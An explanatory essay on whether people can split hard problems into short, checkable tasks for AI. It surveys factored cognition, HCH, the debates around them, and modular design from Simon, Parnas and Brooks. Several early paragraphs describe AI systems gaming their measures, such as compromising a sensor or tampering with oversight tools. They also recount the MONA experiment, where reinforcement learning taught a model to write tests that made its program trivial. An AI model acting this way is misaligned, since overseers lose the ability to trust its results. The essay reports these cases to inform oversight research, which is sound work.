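# Whether people can split hard problems into short, checkable AI tasks

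## What it means to split a hard problem into short AI tasks

Task decomposition means dividing a problem into smaller tasks and planning how to combine their results. In AI safety research, the term also refers to a way of getting work from a capable AI system without giving it a large goal. A person keeps the goal and the plan, while the AI receives short tasks, perhaps a great many, and returns results that somebody can check before using them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes decomposition as a core strategy for scalable oversight, the field's name for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

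The engineer Eric Drexler described something close to this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), a talk at EA Global. In Drexler's account, AI systems perform services, which means doing roughly what somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* extends the idea to superintelligent systems, which people could steer through structured workflows without an autonomous agent pursuing its own agenda.

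Such proposals respond to a worry about giving AI distant goals. People have to judge the work by some measure of the result, and a capable enough system may find it easier to push up the measure than to do the job, for instance by compromising a sensor. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the research organisation Ought, therefore recommends supervising the steps so that nobody has to rely on the final measure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) argues that almost any goal, even a harmless one, can lead a capable agent to dangerous intermediate goals. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that longer tasks give an agent room to tamper with the tools of oversight and to reach situations that people do not know well. In one of its experiments, a language model had to write test cases and then a program that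 passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward) taught the model to write tests that all had the same right answer, which made the program trivial. The model did not learn this trick when the researchers trained each step without regard to the reward of later steps. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that small early errors cascade in long runs, and that the harm is hard to trace by the time it appears.

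One drawback of short steps is that someone other than the AI has to look ahead. In the training method described by Farquhar and colleagues, an overseer does this by estimating how much each step will help later on. An AI trained this way has no reason to learn harmful strategies that nobody understands, but it will not learn brilliant ones that nobody understands either. A person who hands short tasks to a finished model is not using this method, but must still look ahead if the AI does not. Having a person in this role does not guarantee good oversight. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that current ways of building and deploying agents make people worse at overseeing them.

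### The vocabulary, and five jobs for the person

Ought gives the example of someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or hurt them. They first clarify the question (what kind of iron, which benefits, what would settle the decision) and search for candidate papers. They then check whether each paper addresses the question in people like them, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is low enough. They discard any paper that fails a check and combine the rest into a summary answer. If no papers are left, they relax the question and search again.

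That whole procedure, including the step that combines the papers, is a decomposition, or split, and whoever writes it is the decomposer. Each piece of the split is a subtask, such as "Is this study a randomised trial?", and the person or AI that carries it out is the worker. The specification is the written description of what the subtask must deliver, such as a yes or no and the sentence in the paper that supports it. A check is a test of whether the result is acceptable. In this example, a second reader could look up the supporting sentence.

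Context means everything about the whole problem that bears on a subtask. A worker judging whether a study's population resembles the person asking the question needs to be told that the person is, for example, a 25-year-old vegetarian runner. An interface is what two pieces must agree on to fit together. Suppose one worker records doses by the weight of the iron compound in a tablet and another by the weight of the iron itself. A 325-milligram tablet of ferrous sulphate contains about 65 milligrams of iron, so the two tables will differ fivefold when someone merges them, even if each is correct. The integrator is the person or group that understands how the pieces fit and makes them work together, and may also notice mismatches like this one.

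The person still has five jobs: splitting the problem into subtasks, describing each one well enough for a worker who lacks the context, checking the results, combining them into an answer, and revising the split when the results show that it was wrong. Returning to a relaxed question is a small example of such a revision.

The user study *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) found that, for long work, participants gave human colleagues a "compass" of high-level intent but gave AI exhaustive instructions, because they saw it as powerful but brittle. Yet they wanted an AI that would question their premises and help clarify the goal. Such an AI would take over part of the planning, which is meant to stay with the person when a problem is split into short AI tasks.

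### Fifteen minutes and a hundred copies

Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses a thought experiment to explore how far short tasks could go. It considers the questions you could answer in 15 minutes with a computer by looking things up, calculating and weighing considerations. You probably could not say what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like if you had never heard of that branch of physics, because 15 minutes is too short to learn it.

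Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy has your ability and motivation and also gets only 15 minutes, but it runs so fast that you see its answer at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of you. Repeating the step gives each copy 100 copies of its own, and so on. Factored cognition is the general name for solving a thinking task through many small subtasks whose workers do not see the whole task.

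One layer of copies supplies 25 hours of work. The second layer has 10,000 copies and supplies 2,500 hours. The third has a million and supplies 250,000 hours, which is more than a century of full-time work, done in 15-minute pieces. The main limit is therefore how much any one worker can take in, rather than the amount of labour available. If you ask all 100 questions about supersymmetry and do nothing but read the answers, you have nine seconds for each. You could have other copies condense the answers, but then somebody who knows no physics must decide what to keep. You must also have thought of the right questions without knowing any physics yourself.

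Ought thought the fundamental problem was how to reduce long tasks to short, independently meaningful ones. It suggested that the system could do some of this while it runs: "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." That might solve the problem, or it might only move the difficulty to the next level of subtasks. Researchers later argued over whether a tree of human-like workers can understand something that no single worker in it understands, and Ought tested parts of the idea in two experiments with human participants.

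Ought wanted people to record their deliberation as explicit small actions so that a machine-learning system could learn to imitate those actions and people could apply the learned skill repeatedly. Ought's *Factored Cognition* tutorial for programmers adds that explicit steps make a language model's reasoning easier to supervise. In the arrangement described here, the workers at the bottom may see little, but the person at the top, unlike anyone in the thought experiment, has no 15-minute limit and can spend a year on the plan. A failure of the tree of copies would therefore not show that a person with AI workers would fail too.

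### Three kinds of hard problem

The word "hard" is too broad. Some problems are hard because they take a lot of work, even though people understand the main steps of the solution before anyone splits the problem into tasks. These problems have a known outline. The James Webb Space Telescope had one by the time it was deployed. Ought notes that engineers expected it to work because the deployment followed a well-understood plan and the telescope consisted of well-understood modules. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, mentions a more ordinary example, an architect who takes a standard house design off the shelf.

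With other problems, nobody has the solution yet, but people have solved enough similar ones to know what sort of pieces to expect. Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, quotes an old account of how the British Admiralty designed a new battleship. The Sea Lords set the speed, radius of action, guns and armour. The naval constructors drew an approximate hull, the engineers placed the machinery and the ordnance department placed the guns. Others added torpedoes, electricity, boats, signals and navigation, until some fourteen departments had contributed. Near the end, their requirements usually turned out to overlap, and they settled the compromises in conferences. Each department had a fairly well-defined job, but the director who drew up the first schemes needed a good general knowledge of gunnery, engineering, armour, signalling and the rest. He did not need to be the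 best expert in any of these fields, but he had to know roughly what each expert would ask for so that his schemes left room for their parts.

With other problems, nobody knows what form the solution will take, so nobody can list its pieces. A disease with no known mechanism is one example, and much of AI alignment research, which Ought hoped to reduce to short tasks, is probably another. These are the genuinely hard problems, along with familiar kinds of problems whose outcome depends on an unfamiliar connection.

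Simon would not have accepted sharp lines between the three. He sees no real boundary between well structured and ill structured problems, since the structure depends partly on what the solver knows and can compute. In his example, a creative architect designing a house starts with almost no constraints and recalls requirements as the design goes on. At each moment the architect works on a piece that is "well structured in the small" while the house as a whole remains ill structured. Simon admits that the architect is likely to neglect the relations between the pieces, and that a later decision can undo an earlier one without the architect noticing.

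Simon also grants that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem, and only a fraction into solving it afterwards. If so, a person who does the structuring and leaves the rest to an AI still does a large share of the work. Simon and Allen Newell rejected the stronger claim that structuring is all the real work. If it were, they replied, only the first of several tasks from the same environment would present any problem, because the solver could reuse the structure on the others. This is a good answer where tasks repeat, but it is less help with a problem nobody has met before, because there is no earlier structure to reuse.

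### An invented example: the fading batteries

In a made-up case, a company makes battery packs for delivery scooters, and this year's packs lose a fifth of their capacity within months. The company's chemists had put a new additive into the cells, and its software team had sent out a new charging schedule that holds the cells at a higher voltage for the last half hour. Either change alone would have been harmless, but together they damage the battery because the additive breaks down at the higher voltage.

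| Capacity left after 500 charges (invented figures) | Old charging schedule | New charging schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Old additive | 95% | 94% |
| New additive | 95% | 78% |

A manager who knows none of this splits the investigation by department and gives each piece to an AI worker. The chemistry worker reads the laboratory's records and reports that the additive holds up under standard conditions, but the laboratory's standard conditions still use the old schedule. The software worker finds that the new schedule is safe for the reference cells, which predate the additive. The manufacturing worker finds every weld and coating within tolerance, and the customer data worker finds that nobody is riding harder than last year. The manager checks all four reports against the records and finds no mistakes. The packs keep fading, because the fault is in the bottom right corner of the table, where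 the additive is combined with the new schedule, and no subtask covered that combination.

Even if AI labour is cheap enough for the manager to order a check of every combination of changes, somebody first has to list the changes, and to think of a software update as a change to the battery. A dozen changes in the year make 66 pairs, which is a feasible number to check. They also make 220 triples, which would matter if cold weather or a new supplier plays a part.

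A better split takes no chemistry. The manager could ask the worker with the customer data to sort the faded packs by date of manufacture and software version in one table. This task is short, anyone can check the result, and it would point almost directly to the cause. So a good split can require much less than the full diagnosis, but someone has to suspect that the date and the software version should be looked at together. A battery engineer who is familiar with this kind of problem might well suspect that, but a manager who divides the work by department doesn't know what kind of problem it is.

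Something similar happened in an experiment by Xu and colleagues, who tested a method in which an AI divides a task into subtasks and people answer the ones it is unsure of. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but they left out the question of whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. An AI wrote the subtasks, so the result does not show that a person would have lost that question too. Shi and colleagues write that the question of which tasks split usefully "remains open". For a person who wants AI help with a hard problem, much depends on whether writing a good split already takes the understanding they hoped to get from the AI.

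## The argument that a good split needs the understanding it was meant to replace

The case against leaving people to write the splits fits into four steps:

1. A good split divides a problem into parts that have little effect on each other, so that a worker can do one part without knowing about the rest.
2. Which parts have little effect on each other is a fact about the solution.
3. The person who writes the split does not have the solution, or they would not need the AI.
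4. So the person can write a good split only by luck.

In the battery example, a manager who knew why the packs were fading would have put chemistry and software in the same task, but would have had no reason to order an investigation.

### Knowing the structure without the solution

The argument does not hold for every problem. To multiply 12 by 17 in your head, you probably work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34. You can write that split without knowing that the answer is 204, because it relies on a rule that holds for every multiplication. A large search can be just as easy to divide. If you wanted to find the best neighbourhood to live in among hundreds of cities, and had many copies of yourself to help, you could send one copy to judge each feature of each neighbourhood, such as safety or price, have another copy weigh up the features, and then compare the neighbourhoods in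 pairs until one is left. You can write this plan before you know where you will live. In both cases, the split depends on the problem's structure, which you know long before you know the solution.

When labour is cheap, it also matters less whether the parts affect each other. A manager who suspects that chemistry and software might interact can order one more task that covers both. This costs more and the worker needs more context, but the split still works. A person who lacks the solution may still know a great deal else, as the director of the battleship design did.

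With other problems, you cannot write the split until you have the main idea of the solution. Rafael Harth, who has written a long analysis of factored cognition, gives an exercise from a linear algebra textbook. The task is to prove that no linear operator T on seven-dimensional real space makes T² + T + I nilpotent, which would mean that applying T² + T + I enough times turns every vector into zero. Because seven is odd, T must by a standard theorem multiply some nonzero vector v by a real number λ, called an eigenvalue. T² + T + I then multiplies v by λ² + λ + 1, which is always positive because it equals (λ + ½)² + ¾. So applying T² + T + I repeatedly never turns v into zero.

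Someone who has never heard of eigenvalues can check that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾. But Harth already had the proof when dividing it into claims like this one. A student stuck on the exercise is probably missing the idea of looking at an eigenvalue, and without that idea cannot write any of these subtasks.

So the argument holds for only some problems. How much that matters depends on how many kinds of problem someone needs to split.

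### HCH

The scheme that most needs good splits is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2016. A person called Hugh can ask a machine questions, and it answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Ought's thought experiment leads to HCH if you keep adding layers. Christiano wanted HCH to be a precise stand-in for the judgement a person would reach under ideal conditions, and did not know how capable it would be.

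Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a training method that approximates an endless tree of people, which nobody can build. A person answers a hard question by putting easier ones to an AI model, and the model then learns to give the person's answer directly. The improved model can help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The researchers tested the method on algorithmic problems, for which programmers already know good splits.

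*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) gives a small example of such a step. You want to know whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, and your helper does not know. You ask how people measure solubility, and the helper says they measure how much dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. You then ask how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar is about six times more soluble. If you did not already know how to measure solubility, you needed the first answer to write the last two questions, and so got the understanding that the split needed from a subtask.

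Christiano also asked what repeated steps of this kind could never achieve. If A is a way of answering questions, amplifying it gives A⁺, which is what a person can do by using A many times. An obstruction divides all possible ways of answering into a low group and a high group, where amplifying a member of the low group never produces anything as good as a member of the high group. Repeated amplification that starts in the low group therefore stays there.

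Christiano described a possible case in which the copies have to write a very good textbook on general relativity. Each copy works for one day and none has learned calculus before, so perhaps none can learn the theory in time. The copies would then have to write correct explanations of a theory that none of them understands. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem."

If the workers in HCH cannot split a problem, none of them can spend longer on it, because they all have the same short time limit. A person with AI workers can take longer. HCH also has to split the subproblems, and then their subproblems. Suppose a project has 100 essential subproblems, and each independently has a 99% chance of being split well. The chance that all 100 are split well is about 37%.

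### Yudkowsky's challenge and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, asked where the understanding in such a tree would be. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he imagined copies of someone who knows only arithmetic, could learn algebra by the end of a day, and stops working after that day. He asked how they would invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses information about second derivatives. He chose this example because no everyday comparison conveys the method well enough for someone to use it in a design.

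The copies could perhaps do it by acting as parts of a computer, passing symbols around according to rules they do not understand. But then their good intentions would not help, because a person who does not understand a piece of work cannot tell whether it serves a good purpose, and nobody in this tree would understand the work. Christiano answered that the scheme aimed to combine the parts without introducing any process that searches for harmful strategies, and did not assume that well-meaning parts always make a well-meaning whole. He thought they disagreed about how far thinking can be decomposed, and hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

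The discussion below Yudkowsky's post showed that the disagreement depends on how long it takes to catch up on other people's work. One commenter thought that some scientific problems, such as how to run a copy of a human brain on a computer, need at least a year of a competent scientist's reasoning however you divide them. Christiano asked whether this meant that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could not match one scientist working for a year, even though their combined time would be more than 1,900 years. The commenter conceded that a week each could be enough, but not ten minutes. In a week, a scientist can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and still add something, but ten minutes leaves no time to catch up. Another participant suspected that on the most interesting problems, catching up might take the whole week.

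Christiano claimed that workers can share any knowledge that people can write down formally, including calculus. One worker can track one condition that a theory must satisfy while another tracks a second, and formal steps will lead them to the same conclusions as intuition, but more slowly. Instead of relying on a flash of insight, the tree of workers could try a huge number of ideas and check each one, as long as the workers can split the checking too. But he accepted that a skill learned through practice might exist only in one person's brain, so the tree would have to learn it from scratch.

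This answer works well for a theory that somebody has already written down, but less well for Yudkowsky's question of how the workers would come up with the theory in the first place. In principle they could find it by trying ideas at random, but only with a great deal of labour and a reliable way to recognise the right idea.

In 2018 Christiano expected to see good demonstrations that people can break such work into tiny pieces within a year or two. When a reader asked two years later, Christiano reported reasonable progress on easier problems but said it had been much slower than hoped.

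### Wentworth's evidence from business

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that nobody needed to wait for experiments. In a 2022 essay that Wentworth described as a deliberately one-sided rant, the main evidence is ordinary office life. Anyone who has worked for a while in a company with more than a dozen people, Wentworth argued, knows that people are bad at splitting up thinking work. (The essay also cites a participant's account of Ought's relay experiment, which differs in some details from the official write-up.)

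Wentworth's explanation is that good places to divide a problem are scarce and people rarely find new ones. Anyone who could find them reliably would make a lot of money, so the shortage isn't due to a lack of effort. Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets in interchangeable goods work, and is more hopeful about mathematics than about real-world problems. But a scheme like HCH has to work on all the subproblems of AI alignment, and a single subproblem that people can't split may make it fail.

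A critic objected that large companies achieve things that individuals cannot. Wentworth replied that 100 people will of course get more done in a month than one person, but the question for HCH is whether they can do it when nobody does a large part of the work alone. An engineer who had worked on many hardware teams similarly observed that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but they have to explain things to each other constantly, because the best fix for a laser problem may be to change the software. The engineer expected the project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, took over the work.

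Wentworth's best example is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner has only a rough idea of what they want and knows little law, while the lawyer knows contracts but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expects the contract they produce will usually be much worse than one written by an owner who is also an expert in contract law. The same thing happens with a product designer and an engineer, a case Wentworth had seen first-hand. The proposal to give AI short tasks divides knowledge in a similar way, since one party knows the goal and the other has the expertise.

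The example shows a loss of quality, though, not a failure. Every day, owners sign contracts that lawyers drew up, and most of these contracts are presumably adequate. Experienced lawyers also know what to ask because they have worked with many owners with similar needs. Wentworth gives no measurements, so it is hard to say how large the loss is, or how much of it would remain if the lawyer were an AI that could read all of the owner's correspondence. But giving the AI all that context would make the tasks less separate.

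### Shared goals and more workers

Wei Dai, who is also sceptical of HCH, doubted that companies are a fair comparison. Economists attribute many of the inefficiencies of firms and markets to people wanting different things. For example, an employee may claim credit for a colleague's work or hide a mistake. The copies in HCH all want the same thing, so most of these inefficiencies might disappear.

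Sharing a goal might not remove coordination problems, according to Wentworth, who had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where nearly everyone worked toward the same goal and coordination was still a problem. People who share a goal still have to find out what each of them knows. In the discussion of the essay, someone described a shared house during the pandemic whose members trusted each other to be honest about their contacts but still spent hours every week negotiating rules. Most of the negotiating stopped after they agreed that each person would pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Wei Dai answered that hours of negotiation don't necessarily matter to a tree with unlimited free labour.

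That reply works for costs, but plenty of labour does not help if nobody thinks of the right question. The four workers in the battery example missed the fault even though they had no conflicting interests. Wentworth makes the related point that if you know too little about a field to tell real experts from impressive frauds, you probably also know too little to choose somebody who can.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, put more weight on the size of the tree. If each worker can ask two questions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. In Wentworth's experience, organisations get worse as they grow, and he saw no reason to expect this to reverse at some enormous size. Shah thought the work of such a tree would look nothing like one person's reasoning and could come much closer to trying everything.

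The numbers partly support Shah. Twenty considerations can be sorted into groups in about 52 trillion ways, which is far too many for a person with AI workers to try but very few for 10³⁰ workers. Still, somebody has to list the 20 considerations and recognise a good grouping. Wentworth was more impressed by another of Shah's points. Since every worker is a copy of the same model, its designers could put great effort into one set of working methods and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth replied that if the scheme depends on this, researchers should test it on people first.

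### Asking for the split

Ought suggested that a person who does not know how to split a problem could make that question a subtask. The helper who answers it may be an AI that knows far more about the field, and experiments can test whether AI systems write good splits. In HCH, however, no helper at any level has more time or knowledge than the person asking.

Harth has another reason to doubt that this works. People rarely write a whole split and then carry it out. They ask a question, learn from the answer, and ask a better one. If each answer increases your understanding by a fixed fraction c, then t questions multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. Suppose a worker in HCH has time for 20 questions and each excellent answer adds 10%, so that the worker ends up with 6.7 times their initial understanding. Someone who works alone for months might gain only 1% from each question but ask 1,000 of them, which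 multiplies their understanding by about 21,000. The figures are invented and real progress is much less regular, but they show how being able to keep asking questions can matter more than the quality of each answer.

Asking for the best questions in advance avoids this only if the helper can find them without going through the same process. Harth thinks that finding the perfect questions would be about as hard as solving the problem. This is a serious difficulty for a worker who has an hour, but a much smaller one for a person who can work with AI for a year and revise the split after every answer, as the person asking about salt and sugar did on a small scale.

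### The step that stays whole

Harth points out that dividing a problem always leaves one step that people cannot divide, however finely they split the rest. If the subtasks return the answers s₁, s₂, …, sₙ and the proposed answer to the whole problem is s, somebody has to judge whether those answers together imply s. They can hand parts of this judgement to other workers, but must then judge whether those workers' answers settle it. Each worker in HCH has to understand one such step as a whole, even if nobody understands the entire tree.

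Harth therefore asks how quickly this step gets harder as the problems get harder, assuming the worker can get perfect answers to slightly easier problems. If the step barely gets harder, the tree can solve very difficult problems. If it gets harder quickly, at some level a worker will have every answer they asked for and still be unable to work out what follows from them.

The manager whose battery packs were fading had to take a step like this at the end. The four reports were true, but they did not explain why the packs faded. A manager who noticed this would know that a subtask was missing, though not which one. So judging the last step can also reveal a bad split, and it can take less knowledge than writing a good one.

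### The version that survives

People can split some problems without relying on luck, because they can often see a problem's structure before they have the solution and can learn more of it from the first few subtasks. But some problems need an idea that shows which considerations belong together, as the eigenvalue did in Harth's exercise. If the person lacks that idea and does not find it through trial and error or from the answers to earlier subtasks, AI workers who stay within their subtasks will not make up for its absence. The person also has to understand how the subtasks affect each other well enough to judge whether the results solve the problem, but does not need to know how to do each subtask.

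This version of the argument is enough to cast doubt on HCH, since a single problem of this kind could stop it. Whether a person with AI workers and plenty of time could succeed depends largely on how common such problems are.

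## Where a problem can be cut: modular design and conceptual integrity

Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that most complex systems in nature and society consist of parts that people can study almost separately. If he is right, problems that nobody can split in advance may be fairly rare.

Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the cubicles within a room have evened out, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature.

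Simon called such a system nearly decomposable because interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. In the short run, each room's temperature changes almost independently of the others. In the long run, a room responds only to the overall temperature of the others, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. A problem with this structure is ideal for splitting into short tasks, because the person in charge never has to track the details inside each part.

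Simon admitted that near-decomposability is a "rather strong property" and that very few conceivable systems have it. He thought it common in the real world, where atoms hold together more tightly within a molecule than between molecules, and employees deal more with their own department than with others. But he made an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most other parts of an economy. People had also studied the systems in his examples closely enough to know which links were weak, whereas someone facing a disease with no known mechanism lacks that knowledge.

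### Two watchmakers and a safe

Simon illustrates the value of dividing work into stable pieces with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. If Tempus stops to answer the telephone, his unfinished watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

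Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row without an interruption. The chance of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043, so he finishes roughly 43 watches in a million attempts. Hora needs only ten parts in a row, and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, so he completes about nine out of ten subassemblies he starts. He has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch, counting the watch itself, but Simon estimated that Tempus still needs about 4,000 times as long. This estimate is rough. If you count every piece the two men put in place, Tempus needs about 2.3 million per watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of about 2,000.

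The story begins after Hora has designed a watch with stable subassemblies. Tempus could not have caught up by sorting his parts into a hundred piles of ten, because the piles would not have held together.

Another of Simon's examples is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each, which makes 100¹⁰ combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can search each dial separately, which takes about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 altogether. The essay *My decomposition of the alignment problem* describes the same advantage of splitting a problem, and adds that the problem, not the solver, determines which parts can vary independently.

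Without the clicks, you could still give each dial to a different worker, but no worker would know when to stop. The saving depends on being able to check each piece before the others are finished.

### Parnas's index program

Simon explains why good cuts help but gives little advice on finding them. Parnas (1972) offered a rule in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* and illustrated it with a small program. The program reads lines of text, such as book titles, and makes further versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "War and Peace" also becomes "and Peace War" and "Peace War and". It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title under any of its words.

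Parnas thought most programmers would divide the work into modules (separate pieces) by processing step. One module reads the lines into memory, a second records where each shifted version begins, a third sorts the versions and a fourth prints them. A control module runs the other four in order.

His alternative was to list the design decisions likely to change and hide each one inside a single module. A new line storage module contains all the code that depends on how the text is stored in memory. Other modules call its functions to get, for example, the third letter of the second word in line five. Similarly, modules that use the shift module work the same way whether it stores the shifted lines or computes them on request.

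| Decision that changes | Modules to rewrite if the division follows the steps | Modules to rewrite if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All five | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All five | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of storing them in full | Shift, sorting, output | Shift |
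| Sorting the whole list once, before printing | Sorting, output | Sorting |

The two divisions can produce identical finished programs, but they differ in what each programmer has to know while writing or changing the program. If the work is divided by steps, the groups have to design the memory tables together before any of them can work alone. If it is divided by hidden decisions, they need to agree only on the names, inputs and outputs of some functions.

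This matters for the claim that splitting a problem well requires knowing its solution. Parnas could give storage its own module without knowing the best way to store the lines, but he had to know that storage was an open decision and that a careless division would make the whole program depend on it. He knew this because he understood programs of this kind well. Even so, he made a mistake in dividing a program that a good programmer could have written in a week or two. He specified the order in which the shift module listed its lines, which needlessly ruled out some ways of writing the module, and he noticed this only with hindsight.

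### Finding the cut in a table

Engineers use a design structure matrix, a table of which parts depend on which, to find where a design can be cut. A mark in the matrix means that if the part in the column changes, the part in the row may have to change too (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016, *The mirroring hypothesis*). Here is an invented matrix for a cordless vacuum cleaner.

| | Motor | Filter | Battery | Dust bin | Charger |
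|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Motor** | – | x | x | | |
| **Filter** | | – | | x | |
| **Battery** | x | | – | | x |
| **Dust bin** | | x | | – | |
| **Charger** | | | x | | – |

The motor and the battery have to suit each other, as do the battery and the charger. The filter has to fit the dust bin, and the bin has to leave room for the filter. The motor must also be strong enough to pull air through the filter. No cut is obvious in this order, but you can list the same parts in a different one:

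| | Motor | Battery | Charger | Filter | Dust bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Motor** | – | x | | x | |
| **Battery** | x | – | x | | |
| **Charger** | | x | – | | |
| **Filter** | | | | – | x |
| **Dust bin** | | | | x | – |

The cut comes after the charger, so one team can design the three electrical parts and another can design the filter and bin. Only one of the seven marks crosses between the two groups.

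Five parts can form groups in only 52 ways, so anyone could find this cut by trial and error. With hundreds of parts, finding the best division is very hard even for a computer, but a reasonable one may be good enough. Filling in the marks is usually harder than finding the division. Someone who did not know that a fine filter strains the motor would leave that mark out, and the table would make it look as if the two teams never need to speak. The manager with the fading batteries was missing such a mark, between the additive and the charging schedule.

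### Design rules and the IBM System/360

The two vacuum cleaner teams can deal with the remaining mark by agreeing at the start on how much the filter may resist the air. Each team can then do as it likes within that limit. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School call such a decision a design rule in their book *Design Rules* (2000). Everyone has to obey it, and it has to stay fixed while the rest of the design changes. The function names in Parnas's program are design rules too. *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006) gives three purposes for splitting up a design according to a formal plan: to make complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel and to allow for an uncertain future.

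Baldwin and Clark's main example is the IBM System/360, a family of computers that IBM announced in 1964. Until then, IBM had sold several families that could not run each other's programs, so a customer who outgrew one machine often had to rewrite all their programs for the next. The System/360's architects decided that all its models would use the same instructions and data formats, and would connect to disk drives and printers through a standard interface. Teams in different laboratories could then design processors and drives separately. Other companies eventually made drives that worked with IBM's machines, and Colfer and Baldwin recount how the computer industry broke up into specialised firms.

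The architects had to know that a computer would have a processor, memory, storage and printers, which decisions tied these together, and which of those decisions they could safely freeze, but they didn't have to know how a disk drive would work ten years later. The chief architects, Gene Amdahl, Gerrit Blaauw and Fred Brooks, had learned much of this by working on earlier IBM machines. Colfer and Baldwin describe the general process in the same order: designers map the dependencies, find out what causes them, and only then remove some of them with rules. The System/360 is therefore good evidence that a few people can split an enormous job when its outline is known, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same for a kind of machine that nobody has built.

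### Cutting too finely or too coarsely

If the planner has to guess where the parts interact, some mistakes do more harm than others. In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) simulated designs made of 30 yes-or-no decisions. The true grouping was five groups of six, with strong interactions inside each group and a few weak ones between groups. Each decision contributed a score between 0 and 1 that depended on its own setting and those of the decisions that affected it. A design's performance was the average of these scores, so a random design scored about 0.5.

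The simulated planner did not know the true groups and divided the decisions equally among teams. In every round, each team considered changing one of its decisions and did so if this improved the team's own average. With the correct five teams, performance levelled off at 0.680. A single team in charge of everything could try only one change per round and reached 0.663 after 100 rounds. With 30 teams of one decision each, performance fluctuated between about 0.565 and 0.575. Each team's changes improved its own score but disrupted its neighbours' scores, and the neighbours' next changes disrupted its score in return.

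Small errors did little harm, since three or six teams did about as well as five. Ten or more teams did significantly worse. The single team was slow but kept improving, and after 1,000 rounds it reached 0.685. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure should prefer pieces that are too large. They got the opposite result only when copying pieces from each other was the sole way designs could improve. When the teams could copy pieces and also improve their own, cutting too finely was again the worse mistake.

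This result is awkward for the plan of giving AI only short tasks, because the safety argument favours small pieces but a planner who does not know how the decisions interact should hand out large ones. In the simulation, however, Ethiraj and Levinthal varied the number of pieces but always gave each team a run of neighbouring decisions, so a coarse division kept most of the related decisions together. They did not test a planner who puts related decisions in different pieces, which was the mistake in the battery case. They also left out the difficulty of understanding a large piece, which is a main reason for dividing a problem.

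Ethiraj and Levinthal illustrate the danger with Intel's Itanium chip. As many as 500 people worked on it in separate groups, without knowing exactly how their pieces would fit together. When the team first laid the pieces out on one plan in 1996, the chip was much too big to manufacture economically. Managers solved that with a new manufacturing process that shrank every wire and transistor. When engineers then sped up slow signals in their own modules, they disturbed the timing elsewhere, and a single change could create work for several hundred other people.

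### Brooks's case for a few architects

Fred Brooks managed the development of the System/360 and then of its operating system, which was late and full of errors. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he explained why adding people had not helped. If everyone in a group of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, n(n − 1)/2 pairs need to talk. Ten people make 45 pairs and 200 make 19,900. Doubling the staff roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

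Brooks wanted one architect, or a very small group who think alike, to decide what the system would do and how it would appear to its users. The others would decide how to build it. He thought this was the only way to get conceptual integrity, which means that a design follows one consistent set of ideas, and he considered this the most important quality a system can have. He also adopted the programmer Harlan Mills's proposal to organise programmers like surgical teams, in which one person does the central work and the rest assist. If 200 people work in 20 such teams, only the 20 leaders, who form 190 pairs, have to agree on the design.

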